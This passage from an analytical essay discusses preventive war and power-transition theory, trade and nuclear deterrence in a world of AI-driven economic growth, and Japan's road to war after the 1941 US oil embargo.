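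To estimate roughly how fast an economy would have to grow to cause shifts like these, suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined output, and return to Fearon's condition with one period as a year. If the economies start equal and δ is 0.9, the rival would have to outgrow the declining state by 25% in a single year to make even a costless war worthwhile. More patient leaders would go to war over a smaller gap, and at a δ of 0.95 the figure falls to 11%. At the same δ, it is about 7% for a dominant state that starts with 80% of the combined output, close to the pace at which China gained on the United States in its fastest decades. If war cost the dominant state five years' worth of the stake, the necessary gap would rise to about 15%.

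In practice, military strength doesn't change in step with output each year, so the actual threshold is probably higher. The arithmetic supports Monteiro and Debs's view that large enough economic shifts are rare, but a rival growing at 30% a year could produce one.

Powell describes another route to war that doesn't depend on the speed of the shift. A state that wants to keep what it has must keep spending enough on its forces to deter an attack. If doing this forever would cost more than the expected cost of eliminating the threat once, the state may prefer to fight. A long, slow decline could bring a state to this point even though each year's loss is small, because it would be spending a growing share of its income on defence as its economy shrank relative to its rival's.

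### Why the rising state doesn't buy peace

A rising state that foresees an attack has good reason to prevent it by giving up some of its future strength. Thomas Chadefaux shows that, when both sides have full information, a shift in power never leads to war if they can negotiate over the sources of that power. States sometimes do this by demilitarising a border zone or abandoning a weapons programme. Chadefaux concludes that when war happens, something must have made such a negotiation impossible or too difficult, such as domestic politics or other countries' interests. Fearon finds the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours gain some too.

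Economic growth is one of the harder things to bargain away. A government can return a province or scrap a fleet, and the other side can check that it has done so. Few governments could promise to keep their economy small when their people want to be richer. A state could limit the army that its growth pays for, but it would keep the factories and could rearm later.

The rising state could also pay the declining state in money. In the example where the chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and war costs 1, war is worth 6 to the declining state and peace is worth at most 3.7. If the rising state borrowed 2.3 and gave it to the declining state, the declining state would do as well as by fighting, and the rising state could repay the loan from the larger share it would soon have. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market of this kind to the standard model. In that model, higher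 interest rates make war more likely, and the most dangerous shifts in power are improbable but extreme, plausibly because lenders won't offer much against a gain that will probably never arrive.

Outside enforcement can also solve the problem, as it partly did for Spain and Portugal, though no one today has the kind of authority over great powers that the Pope had over them. Columbus's voyages quickly turned Spain from a lesser rival into a competitor for overseas empire, and Portugal was rumoured to be preparing a fleet. Pope Alexander VI drew a line dividing the new lands, Portugal objected, and the Treaty of Tordesillas moved the line west in 1494. The Belfer Center's summary attributes the peace partly to exhaustion, since neither crown could easily afford another war, but more to the threat of excommunication, which both monarchs feared enough to keep their word even when Spain turned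 out to have the better half of the Americas.

### Counting overtakings

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to measure power. Among the strongest contenders, war broke out only where one country was overtaking another, as the theory predicts. But it broke out in only five of the ten cases of overtaking. Those five cases came from the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars, a small number of wars from which to draw a general law.

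The theory explains the other five cases by holding that those challengers were satisfied with the existing order. That may be right, but it is hard to check. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the roundtable, concedes that researchers have not fully worked out how to measure a state's dissatisfaction. Chan finds the line between "revisionist" and "status quo" states arbitrary, and doubts that the evidence shows China is revisionist. Without an independent measure, researchers may be tempted to call a challenger dissatisfied because it went to war.

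Allison's count has drawn heavier criticism. Richard Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, faults its vague definitions, its neglect of other causes and its selection of cases. He notes that Allison uses an appendix titled "Seven Straw Men" to answer the objection that the data set is too small. But the objection has merit. Even if the sixteen cases were independent, twelve wars would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from just under half to over nine in ten. And the cases are not independent, since the Habsburgs appear in three of the first four.

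Some of the cases also cover such long periods that the two neighbours would probably have fought at least once whatever happened to their relative power. The Habsburgs and the Ottomans fought on and off from 1526 to 1699, and France and the Habsburgs for forty years, in an age when war was frequent. To show that overtaking adds to the danger of war, Allison would need to compare these pairs with others in which neither side was catching up, and the file contains none.

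The choice of cases also affects the result. Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise and found 21 cases. They then dropped three as mainly dynastic or religious, including the contest between France and the Habsburgs, because they judged that such quarrels have little bearing on the United States and China. Those exclusions are reasonable, and they show how much the count depends on judgement. Francis I and Charles V were fighting over Milan, Burgundy and Navarre, and nothing in the summary suggests that either was concerned about the other's economic growth.

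Chan has a different worry, that talk of a trap could help cause a war. Leaders who often hear that power transitions end in war may arm against each other because of it. Ja Ian Chong points out in the same roundtable that Allison, like Chan, hopes to prevent a war. They therefore disagree partly over whether the warning helps.

### Tests on expected shifts

The bargaining models concern what leaders expect, so a fair test has to measure expectations rather than the current balance of power. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future strength. They found that the higher a state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. This is the most direct support for the preventive-war hypothesis, and it covers far more cases than any list of great-power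 rivalries. However, their variable is military odds, and an economy that grew quickly without much of an army would raise those odds only slightly. The result is therefore better evidence that expected power shifts are dangerous than that expected growth is.

Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) argues that wars become more likely the more unequal the two sides are at the start of a transition, and that transitions near parity are not especially dangerous. On this view, the riskiest pairing is a dominant power and a weak but rising state. Schub tested the argument on rivals pursuing nuclear weapons and found strong support. The result agrees with the arithmetic in the table and goes against Organski. It may not carry over to economic growth, because a nuclear weapon shifts the balance of power abruptly and is built at a few sites that an enemy can attack.

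Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge war over AGI unlikely, but think a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

Monteiro and Debs doubt that even weapons programmes fit the simple model. In earlier work they argue that a state will usually not start a programme that others can see, because it can foresee the attack that would follow. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, a summary of that work, argues that war requires uncertainty about what the other side is doing. A state may then attack on suspicion, and sometimes the target turns out not to have been arming at all. National output is much harder to hide than a weapons programme, so on their reasoning open economic growth should produce fewer surprise attacks than secret arming. But growth can't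 be deterred in the same way, because no single government decision creates it.

Estimates of how common preventive wars are depend a good deal on the definition. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes preventive attacks from pre-emptive ones, which a state launches because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. Lindley, in *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, coded 79 major interstate wars and estimated that about 23 (29%) were preventive or pre-emptive. That is far from A.J.P. Taylor's claim about the wars of 1848 to 1918, partly because Taylor was writing only about great powers. He was also describing a motive, and most wars have several.

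Laboratory evidence supports the logic of this view, though not its importance in history. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people bargain in two stages, and between the stages the odds of winning a fight shifted towards one player. The declining player could accept the other's offer or fight. Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit to later terms, as Fearon's model predicts. Letting players talk to each other or meet repeatedly also reduced them, and high fighting costs almost eliminated them when the rising player's first offer was generous enough.

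The models also leave out differences between governments. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller found that declining authoritarian leaders had usually preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies had accommodated the challenger, built up their own forces or looked for allies, depending on what kind of government they faced. The general pattern has held up better than the claim that no democracy had started a preventive war. RAND classes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a preventive attack by a democracy, and Matthew Kocher agrees in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. But Washington feared a weapons programme, and Iraq's economy was not about to overtake that of the United States. Kocher thinks a war between the United States and China as China's economy grows larger is a less pressing possibility than preventive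 attacks like the one on Iraq, but a more serious one.

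## The view that neither is worth a war between nuclear powers

A country that fears economic strangulation, or fears being overtaken, has reason to fight only if war would harm it less than the loss it wants to prevent. There are two arguments that war would harm it more. Liberals have said since the eighteenth century that trade makes war expensive, and their successors added that modern wealth is hard to seize. James Fearon argues in his chapter on AGI that nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest whatever happens to its economy.

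### Lost trade as a cost of war

Modern liberals usually argue from opportunity cost, which is what a country gives up by fighting. War interrupts trade, so the more two countries earn from each other, the more both lose by going to war. In the earlier invented example, the range of deals that both states preferred to war was 20 wide. If war also cost each of them 5 in lost trade, the range would be 30 wide.

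Benjamin Fordham argues in McAllister and colleagues that leaders should count the trade they expect as well as the trade they have. If so, Copeland's trade expectations are a correct measure of the opportunity cost of war, and his theory is closer to liberalism than he admits. The liberal argument that trade discourages war no longer applies once a partner has stopped trading and will not resume, because war puts none of that trade at risk. The argument is therefore more reassuring about displacement, where goods still flow, than about strangulation. Fordham adds that valuable trade can also be a motive for using force against a third country that threatens it.

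The claim that wealth is hard to seize is most closely associated with Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910). Angell argued that the riches of an industrial country consist largely of credit and commerce, which an invader would destroy by seizing them. In his example, a German army that looted the Bank of England would ruin German banks too. The First World War began four years later, but Angell had argued only that such a war would be futile, not that it was impossible. Richard Rosecrance's *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) made a similar case using the years after 1945, when West Germany and Japan grew richer by trading than they had by conquering.

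Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) combined these ideas. Developed countries gain little from taking land, and open financial markets help their governments bargain. A leader who makes threats drives away investment, and accepting that loss shows rivals that the threat is serious. All three writers say more about factories and banks than about oil, which a conqueror can pump, so a state that has lost its fuel supply may still think oil fields are worth capturing.

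### What the statistics show

Wars are so rare that most tests of the liberal argument count militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, found that trade reduced disputes between 1885 and 1992, especially deadly ones. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that between 1870 and 1938 low to moderate interdependence made disputes less likely, but extensive interdependence made them more likely, even when the two countries depended on each other equally. Barbieri found no effect on wars, but the sample contained 270 disputes and only 14 wars, too few to rule out an effect.

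The two sides measure dependence differently. Barbieri uses a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett use trade with the partner as a share of the country's output. A country that trades very little, all of it with one neighbour, is highly dependent by Barbieri's measure and barely dependent by Oneal and Russett's.

The result also depends on which countries are compared. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, found no relationship between trade and peace across all pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992. They did find one among pairs that were neighbours or included a major power, and so had a real opportunity to fight. But disputes are not independent, since one country's quarrel can draw in its allies. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* (2007) allowed for this and found that trade, democracy and shared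 membership of international organisations lost most of their statistical power and did little to predict disputes.

Gartzke claimed that capitalism explains the peace usually credited to democracy. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, showed that this result depended on omitting some communist countries and all years before 1966, on controlling for region, and on a faulty control for time. Dafoe was defending the effect of democracy, so the criticism does not show that capitalism has no effect.

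Gartzke pointed out that low trade can result from hostility as well as cause it. In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects by using the spread of air freight, which boosted trade most between countries whose sea routes are roundabout. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, co-written by one of the study's authors, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, which are about 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but under 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route, gained little. Politics did not determine which pairs benefited, so any difference in conflict probably came from the trade. Doubling trade between two countries cut their chance of militarised conflict by roughly 30%. A test using the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia, produced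 the same result.

This is the best evidence so far that trade itself reduces conflict. It is less informative about the United States and China, because the estimate rests on pairs of countries for which flying made a large difference, and ships already cross the Pacific fairly directly. The estimate also covers conflicts of every size, most of them far smaller than a war between great powers.

Even if trade reduces conflict, lost trade may be a small part of the cost of a great-power war. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examined seven pairs of countries since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade, which often grew afterwards. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, assume a much larger disruption, with war raising the cost of trade between the enemies by about half. They calculate that in 2014 a conventional war with China would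 have cost the United States at most 14.4% of its consumption. Lost trade accounted for about 1.3 points of this, and nearly all the rest came from war damage, which they set to match a 13% fall in output.

Those 1.3 points still affect policy in their model. Each government hides how much it fears a war, because the one that admits it would lose more has to make concessions. Tariffs make the United States less dependent on China, so Washington has to concede less, but they also give both sides less reason for restraint. The best American tariff on Chinese goods is 13% if Washington ignores the risk of war and 8% if it takes the risk into account. This assumes that disputes between the two countries almost always end peacefully. If the chance of a peaceful ending fell below 60%, a tariff of 13% or more would be best.

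The model includes neither deaths nor nuclear weapons. A nuclear exchange would do so much more damage that the lost trade would hardly count.

### Why economic size stops mattering for defence

Fearon begins with the period before nuclear weapons, when an invader could not do as it liked with a population until it had defeated the country's army. The defender's chances therefore depended on the number and quality of its soldiers, tanks and aircraft compared with the invader's, and in the long run on having enough people and industry to supply them. A country that fell far behind economically could lose its independence unless it had a strong ally.

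Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons changed this less through their destructive power than by changing the order of events in war. A state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, even while losing on the battlefield. If a state has a secure second-strike force, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate, an invader puts its own cities at risk however strong its army is.

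Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and a tiny economy compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power. North Korea can now deter an invasion without an ally, and the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons programme or change its other policies.

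North Korea illustrates the argument well, but it is not a clean test because its government may have been safe enough without nuclear weapons. The weapons probably made the government safer, but nobody had invaded the country in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a defence treaty with China from 1961, and Fearon notes that Seoul lies dangerously close to North Korea's conventional missiles.

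If the argument is right, even enormous growth from AI would not help a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In the power-shift condition, the declining state's chance of surviving would no longer fall as its rival grew, and war would do it more harm than attacking could prevent. Being displaced would make the declining state poorer and less influential, but would not expose it to conquest.

### Crises as auctions

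Nuclear states can still fight each other. Fearon compares a crisis between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons. The side losing on the battlefield can always raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

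A little arithmetic shows how the bidding works. Suppose a state gains v if it gets its way and loses D in a nuclear war. It will accept a risk r of nuclear war as long as (1 − r)v is greater than rD, so its highest bid is

r = v / (v + D)

| What the dispute is worth (v) | Loss in a nuclear war (D) | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| 3 | 100 | about 3% |
| 50 | 100 | about 33% |

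A state that values a disputed island at 3 can accept more risk of nuclear war over it than a state that values it at 1, even if the second state's economy is ten times larger. Economic size matters indirectly, because it can help a state win the conventional battle and leave its opponent to choose between conceding and raising the risk. Each state may also misjudge how much the other values the island, and both may then take more risk than they intended.

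Taiwan is the obvious case. It is not part of the American homeland, and an American president may value it less than a Chinese leader does. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might seize such territory or prevent its seizure. For instance, China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. Fearon guesses that the technology would on balance help defenders, since attackers must cross open ground or water. But a country with much faster growth could afford many more missiles and drones, so displacement could still decide who controls places that neither side would risk its cities for.

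### Whether retaliation stays possible

The argument assumes that no country can use AI to disarm another or to block its retaliation. Fearon tests this assumption by asking what even a superintelligent system could not do. He warns that if people may imagine any capability at all, the only policy that can follow is to destroy all AI research at once. The laws of physics would limit such a system. It also could not predict a choice made by a coin toss in a private room, so a state can hide its plans by leaving them partly to chance.

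A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. At 99.9% per launcher, that chance rises to about 82%, which still leaves the attacker with a nearly one in five chance of losing a city.

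These figures assume that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system is more worrying because it could disable all of them together. Fearon proposes disconnecting such systems from outside networks much more rigorously and protecting the necessary radio messages with encryption and printed tables of random codes. No amount of computing power can break these codes if they are used properly. Fearon also thinks that damage to the command system would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

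Missile defence faces similar difficulties. Attackers can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling a small nuclear device into a harbour. Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, seems to have been partly a response to American missile defences.

Others are less sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary published by Lawfare and LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, warns that the first country to do this could dictate terms to the rest of the world, but doubts that arsenals would prove so fragile. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats such a weapon as a real possibility. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed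 by Luisa Rodriguez, agrees with Fearon that AI's effect on retaliation matters more than its effect on growth, and thinks countermeasures would blunt most of the gains in targeting.

The technical case favours Fearon for now, but economic growth still matters. Decoys, quieter submarines and new launchers cost money, and a country has to build them before its rival's sensors improve. A rival growing at 30% a year could force the country to spend an ever larger share of its income on keeping its forces secure. North Korea shows that a poor country can afford a deterrent against today's technology, but it is much less clear that it could keep up with an economy that doubled every three years. Fearon accepts that such a race would be expensive and sometimes dangerous, and thinks the danger would be greatest in a crisis, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike. A leader who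 mistakenly thought the country's deterrent was failing might act on that fear.

### Coercion and strangulation

Fearon says much more about invasion than about lesser kinds of pressure. He argues that a nuclear state can answer any coercive threat on a sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. But a country with a dominant economy could make many demands over market access, technical standards or a neighbour's alliances, each too small to justify that risk. Another country might give way to a long series of them and gradually lose control over its own policies, even though its territory was safe.

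Strangulation is harder to fit into the argument, because a nuclear arsenal does not supply fuel or food. But it can make a cut-off dangerous for the country that imposes it. In the auction, a state running out of something essential has a great deal at stake, like the state in the last row of the table, and would accept risks that its opponent would not. This should deter a rival from attempting a total blockade of a nuclear power.

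A nuclear threat is less useful against an embargo because the supplier has used no force. The embargoed state would have to start the fighting, and a nuclear attack would bring retaliation without restoring the supplies. Partial restrictions are even harder to deter because the loss at any moment is too small to justify much risk. North Korea's nuclear weapons have not ended the sanctions against it, though the sanctions have not brought down its government.

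A nuclear state that lost its oil might instead seize an oilfield in a third country and rely on its arsenal to deter others from intervening. Fearon's reasoning does not rule this out, because it covers attacks on nuclear states but not attacks on their weaker neighbours. Such a war would resemble the wars over Manchuria or Kuwait more than an invasion of a great power. The main danger would be that another nuclear state cared enough about the invaded country to risk escalation over it.

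## Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan's main aim in December 1941 was to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. It attacked the United States, whose industry was about ten times the size of its own, to protect that operation. Japan's leaders left detailed records of their reasoning, which show that they had accepted the risk of war before the United States stopped selling them oil, and that they could have regained the oil by making concessions.

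### From China to Indochina

In ChinaTalk's interview *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart explains that Japanese officers had copied the German army and thought it the best in the First World War. They concluded that Germany had lost in 1918 because the British navy could stop its imports. Japan was even more exposed, since it imported about 90% of its oil, so the army wanted an empire that contained everything Japan needed.

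Japan took Manchuria in 1931 and went to war with the rest of China in 1937. Barnhart calls the second war a mistake by the army's own standards, because it used up scarce materials and antagonised the countries that sold them. Jeffrey Record's study for the US Army War College, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), puts Japan's losses by late 1941 at 180,000 dead and 425,000 wounded. Only 11 of the army's 51 divisions were free to fight in South-East Asia.

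The United States responded with trade controls. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. A year later President Franklin Roosevelt banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some grades of steel and scrap iron, and in September 1940 he extended the ban to all scrap, on which Japanese steelmakers relied. Iron ore and steel followed in December, and then copper. America supplied 80% of the copper Japan needed. Barnhart points out that officials had designed the controls mainly to keep materials from Germany, but Japan had fewer alternatives and suffered more.

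Japan continued to import other oil, three-quarters or more of it from the United States. It asked the Dutch colonial government for a much larger supply, but the talks collapsed in June 1941. Japan had signed the Tripartite Pact, a military alliance with Germany and Italy, in September 1940. Roosevelt came to believe that Japan and Germany were closely coordinating their conquests, though neither told the other its plans.

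When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, some Japanese leaders wanted Japan to attack it from Manchuria. On 2 July an Imperial Conference, a meeting that ratified major decisions in the emperor's presence, decided to advance south first. The policy text, *Japanese Imperial Policy*, commits the government to building an East Asian sphere "no matter what international developments take place". Record quotes another passage stating that the possibility of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan.

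Japan's next target was southern Indochina, a French colony within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. American officials, who were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, saw the move coming. On 24 July Roosevelt hinted to the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that an oil embargo might follow. Two days later he froze Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch did much the same. Japanese forces moved in anyway at the end of the month.

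### Who made the embargo total

The freeze still allowed oil sales, but a Japanese buyer needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the dollars. Roosevelt described this as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk now and then. According to Record, he meant to let reduced quantities through because he thought a complete stop would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. He had said so in October 1940 and again two days after signing the freeze order.

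In Record's account, the officials who ran the licensing system made the embargo total. Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, had wanted harsh sanctions for years, and their departments approved no license applications. Roosevelt found out in August, after returning from a meeting with Winston Churchill, and let the embargo stand. His reasons are unclear, but he may have thought that reopening sales would look like a retreat, or that war was coming anyway. He also needed the hardliners' support for his policy in Europe.

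Japanese records are consistent with an oil cut-off that nobody announced. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a study by former Japanese officers, gives three dates for an American embargo: 1 August, 17 August and 8 October. The first refers only to aviation fuel, and the other two may be careless errors, but a formal ban would have been easier to date.

Timothy Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, argues that American policy was much more deliberate. In this account, Japan came to buy 80% of its oil from a country so far away because Washington wanted it to. By the late 1920s the United States had made itself Japan's largest and steadiest supplier, partly to keep Britain and Japan from realigning with each other. It ended loans to Japan in 1932 and carefully adjusted its strategic exports until July 1941. Lehmann calls the embargo "purposeful", the outcome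 of a policy that began soon after the First World War.

Lehmann's argument helps explain why Washington had so much power over Japan, but Record's better explains how Washington used it in August 1941. A president can want leverage over a rival for twenty years and still want to use it sparingly, since a total embargo leaves little more to threaten. Roosevelt's statements show that he saw the danger of a total embargo. But once he knew that oil sales had stopped and did nothing, the embargo was his policy, whoever had started it.

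Acheson later explained that officials had recognised the danger to the Dutch East Indies, but thought "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking America. Barnhart says this was the consensus at the State Department from 1931 to 1941, where officials assumed that Japan's economy was too vulnerable for its leaders to risk a war. They were right that war would be disastrous for Japan, but its leaders had many of the same figures and still chose to fight.

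### How long the oil would last

The asset freezes cut off between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. Japan's oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less if it fought a major campaign. At the end of October the Planning Board, which managed the war economy, worked out whether captured oil would arrive in time. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another study by former officers, gives the board's estimates. The two columns on consumption are calculated from the board's other figures. All figures are in millions of tons.

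| Year of war | Stock at start | Oil from the south | Stock at end | Implied use | Use per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.70 | 0.56 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 0.70 | 4.75 | 0.40 |

After two years, Japan would have had about eleven days of oil left. If the captured fields had produced 5% less than expected over those two years, it would have run out. With no southern oil at all, it could have fought for about sixteen months. The board did not think that the synthetic fuel industry could fill the gap. It also warned that if Japan waited until March 1942 to attack, oil would run short by the middle of the second year.

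Japan's leaders sometimes heard different estimates of how long the oil would last. In September, Teiichi Suzuki said in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. In November Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said that the armed forces would have no petroleum in two years and "ships will stop moving". Suzuki's figure may have left out the forces' own reserves, but it was the one presented to the conference that first set a deadline for deciding on war.

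American shipbuilding would have put Japan under time pressure even without the embargo. A law of July 1940 provided for 18 new aircraft carriers and increased the US Navy's tonnage by 70%. Japan's navy expected its tonnage to fall from 70% of America's in 1941 to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Its leaders therefore feared falling further behind as well as being cut off from supplies.

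A rough calculation suggests that the oil embargo gave Japan a more urgent reason for war than its gradual naval decline did. Suppose each side's chance of victory equalled its share of the two navies' combined tonnage. Japan's chance would have been about 41% in 1941 and 39% in 1942, before falling to 33% and then 23%. Under Fearon's condition for preventive war, with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of two percentage points in a year would not justify war even if fighting did no damage. But a fleet without fuel has almost no chance of winning. If the embargo was about to cut Japan's chance from 41% to nearly zero, war was worthwhile unless its losses exceeded about three years' worth of what was at stake.

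Japan lost far more than that in the actual war. Its leaders must have underestimated the losses, overestimated their chances of winning, or cared about something that the calculation leaves out. The conference records contain evidence of all three.

### The conferences

On 6 September an Imperial Conference agreed to finish preparing for war by early October while negotiations continued, and to decide to fight if the talks then looked hopeless. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Osami Nagano argued for speed because Japan's oil stocks were shrinking daily and American forces would be too strong to oppose by the second half of 1942. He did not promise victory. He argued that Japan could not invade the United States or break its will, so even winning a great naval battle would not end the war. He proposed that Japan quickly seize the southern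 resources, hold a defensive position around them and see how the world situation developed.

A paper for the same conference, quoted by Record, considered how such a war would end. It concluded that Japan could not expect an American surrender, but that Japanese successes or a British defeat might change American public opinion. The plan's success depended on how an attack on Pearl Harbor would affect the American will to fight, but nobody analysed this, as the political scientist Bruce Russett observes in *No Clear and Present Danger* (1972).

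The conference also listed Japan's minimum demands. The United States and Britain were to stop helping Chiang Kai-shek's government in China, build no new bases in the region and restore trade. In return Japan would not use Indochina to attack any neighbour except China, would leave Indochina once there was a "fair and just" peace, and would respect the neutrality of the Philippines. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, had offered to meet Roosevelt in person. Washington refused a meeting until the two sides had agreed on the main issues, especially Japanese troops in China.

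On 24 September the service chiefs set a firmer deadline, telling the government to choose between war and peace by 15 October. They said operations had to start by mid-November and be mostly over by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked. In their study, the former officers criticize this deadline for putting military needs ahead of diplomacy. Their criticism carries some weight because they had good reason to blame American pressure instead.

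Konoe called four ministers to his house on 12 October. Tojo, then war minister, saw no chance of agreement, because the main obstacle was the stationing of troops abroad. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, left the decision to Konoe. Konoe preferred to keep negotiating and said he could not take responsibility for a war. The records differ on the position of the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda. He had no confidence in the talks according to the cabinet secretary's minutes, but said there was room for agreement according to a document described by JACAR, a Japanese archive. Konoe's cabinet resigned four days later, and Tojo became prime minister.

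The emperor told the new government to reconsider everything without regard to the decision of 6 September. From 23 to 30 October it studied, among other questions, whether it could fight only the Dutch and how accepting the American terms would change Japan's position in China. Its options included attacking at once, or continuing to negotiate and enduring the consequences if the talks failed. The government chose to negotiate until the beginning of December and then fight, and an Imperial Conference approved this on 5 November.

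Japan made two final offers. Under Plan A, which Nomura presented on 7 November, Japan would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement, but keep some in North China, Mongolia and the island of Hainan. Plan B, which he presented on 20 November, mostly set China aside. Japan would advance no further and could move its troops out of southern Indochina, while the United States would supply oil and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China. Tokyo took this last condition to mean an end to American aid for Chiang.

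Secretary of State Cordell Hull rejected Plan B on 26 November and handed over a much more demanding proposal, which included Japanese withdrawal from China. The carrier force that would attack Pearl Harbor sailed the same day, under orders the navy had issued on 21 November. Hull's note therefore did not cause the force to sail, though Tokyo could still have called off the attack if the talks had succeeded. An Imperial Conference formally decided on war on 1 December, and Japan attacked on 7 December.

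### Why Japan attacked the United States as well

The need for oil explains an attack on the Dutch East Indies better than an attack on Hawaii. Japanese planners considered starting with Malaya and leaving the Philippines, an American possession, until last, which might have delayed American entry into the war. They rejected this because the United States could use the time to reinforce the Philippines and then threaten the sea route to the oilfields. Naval leaders also believed that the United States would fight if Britain did.

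Record thinks Japan's leaders overlooked Roosevelt's difficulties at home. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended conscription by a single vote, and Roosevelt had no obvious way to persuade Congress to fight for European colonies. Russett thinks Japan's leaders judged American intentions correctly. Roosevelt promised the British ambassador armed support in early December, and his cabinet had told him that the country would back a war over Malaya or the Indies. Japan's leaders were probably right about Roosevelt, but they could not know what Congress would do. Their attack on American territory meant that Roosevelt no longer had to persuade Congress to fight for European colonies.

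### Why they refused the peaceful way out

The oil embargo was about as severe as an economic threat can be. It would leave the navy unable to move within two years, and Japan had no adequate substitute for the oil. Seizing the Dutch East Indies offered a remedy, because they produced only 3% of the world's oil but enough to meet Japan's import needs. Suzuki thought that Japan could secure the main points in three or four months, begin receiving supplies after about six months and make full use of them after two years. The plan was weakest on transport, since the Planning Board expected new ships to make up for losses, but by the end of the second year of war losses exceeded construction.

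Japan could have regained its trade by leaving China and Indochina, but its leaders refused because they thought they would lose everything they had gained since the 1890s. Yoshimichi Hara, who headed the emperor's advisory council, said that giving in would throw away the gains of two earlier wars as well as Manchuria. A paper for the September conference predicted that the United States would keep demanding more until Japan lay "prostrate" at its feet. This is the hold-up problem as the weaker side sees it, since Washington could not bind itself to make no further demands once Japan gave up China.

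Record concludes that pride and the threat of economic ruin together drove the decision, and that no great power would have accepted the American terms. The American demands would have ended Japan's status as a great power but did not threaten its existence as a country. Japan's leaders rarely drew that distinction. Record quotes Nagano as saying that surrender would mean "spiritual as well as physical ruin", so it was better to go down fighting. In his prepared statement of 6 September, Nagano was calmer and urged the government to avoid any war it could.

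The army and navy made a settlement harder to reach because each ruled out one of the alternatives to war. Russett thinks that the navy might have given up the war in China, but could not accept an indefinite embargo that left its ships without fuel. The army could have lived with delay more easily, but would not leave China, where it had built up its prestige and political influence. The army also saw no reason to object to a naval war unless the navy said that it would lose, and Oikawa avoided saying so on 12 October.

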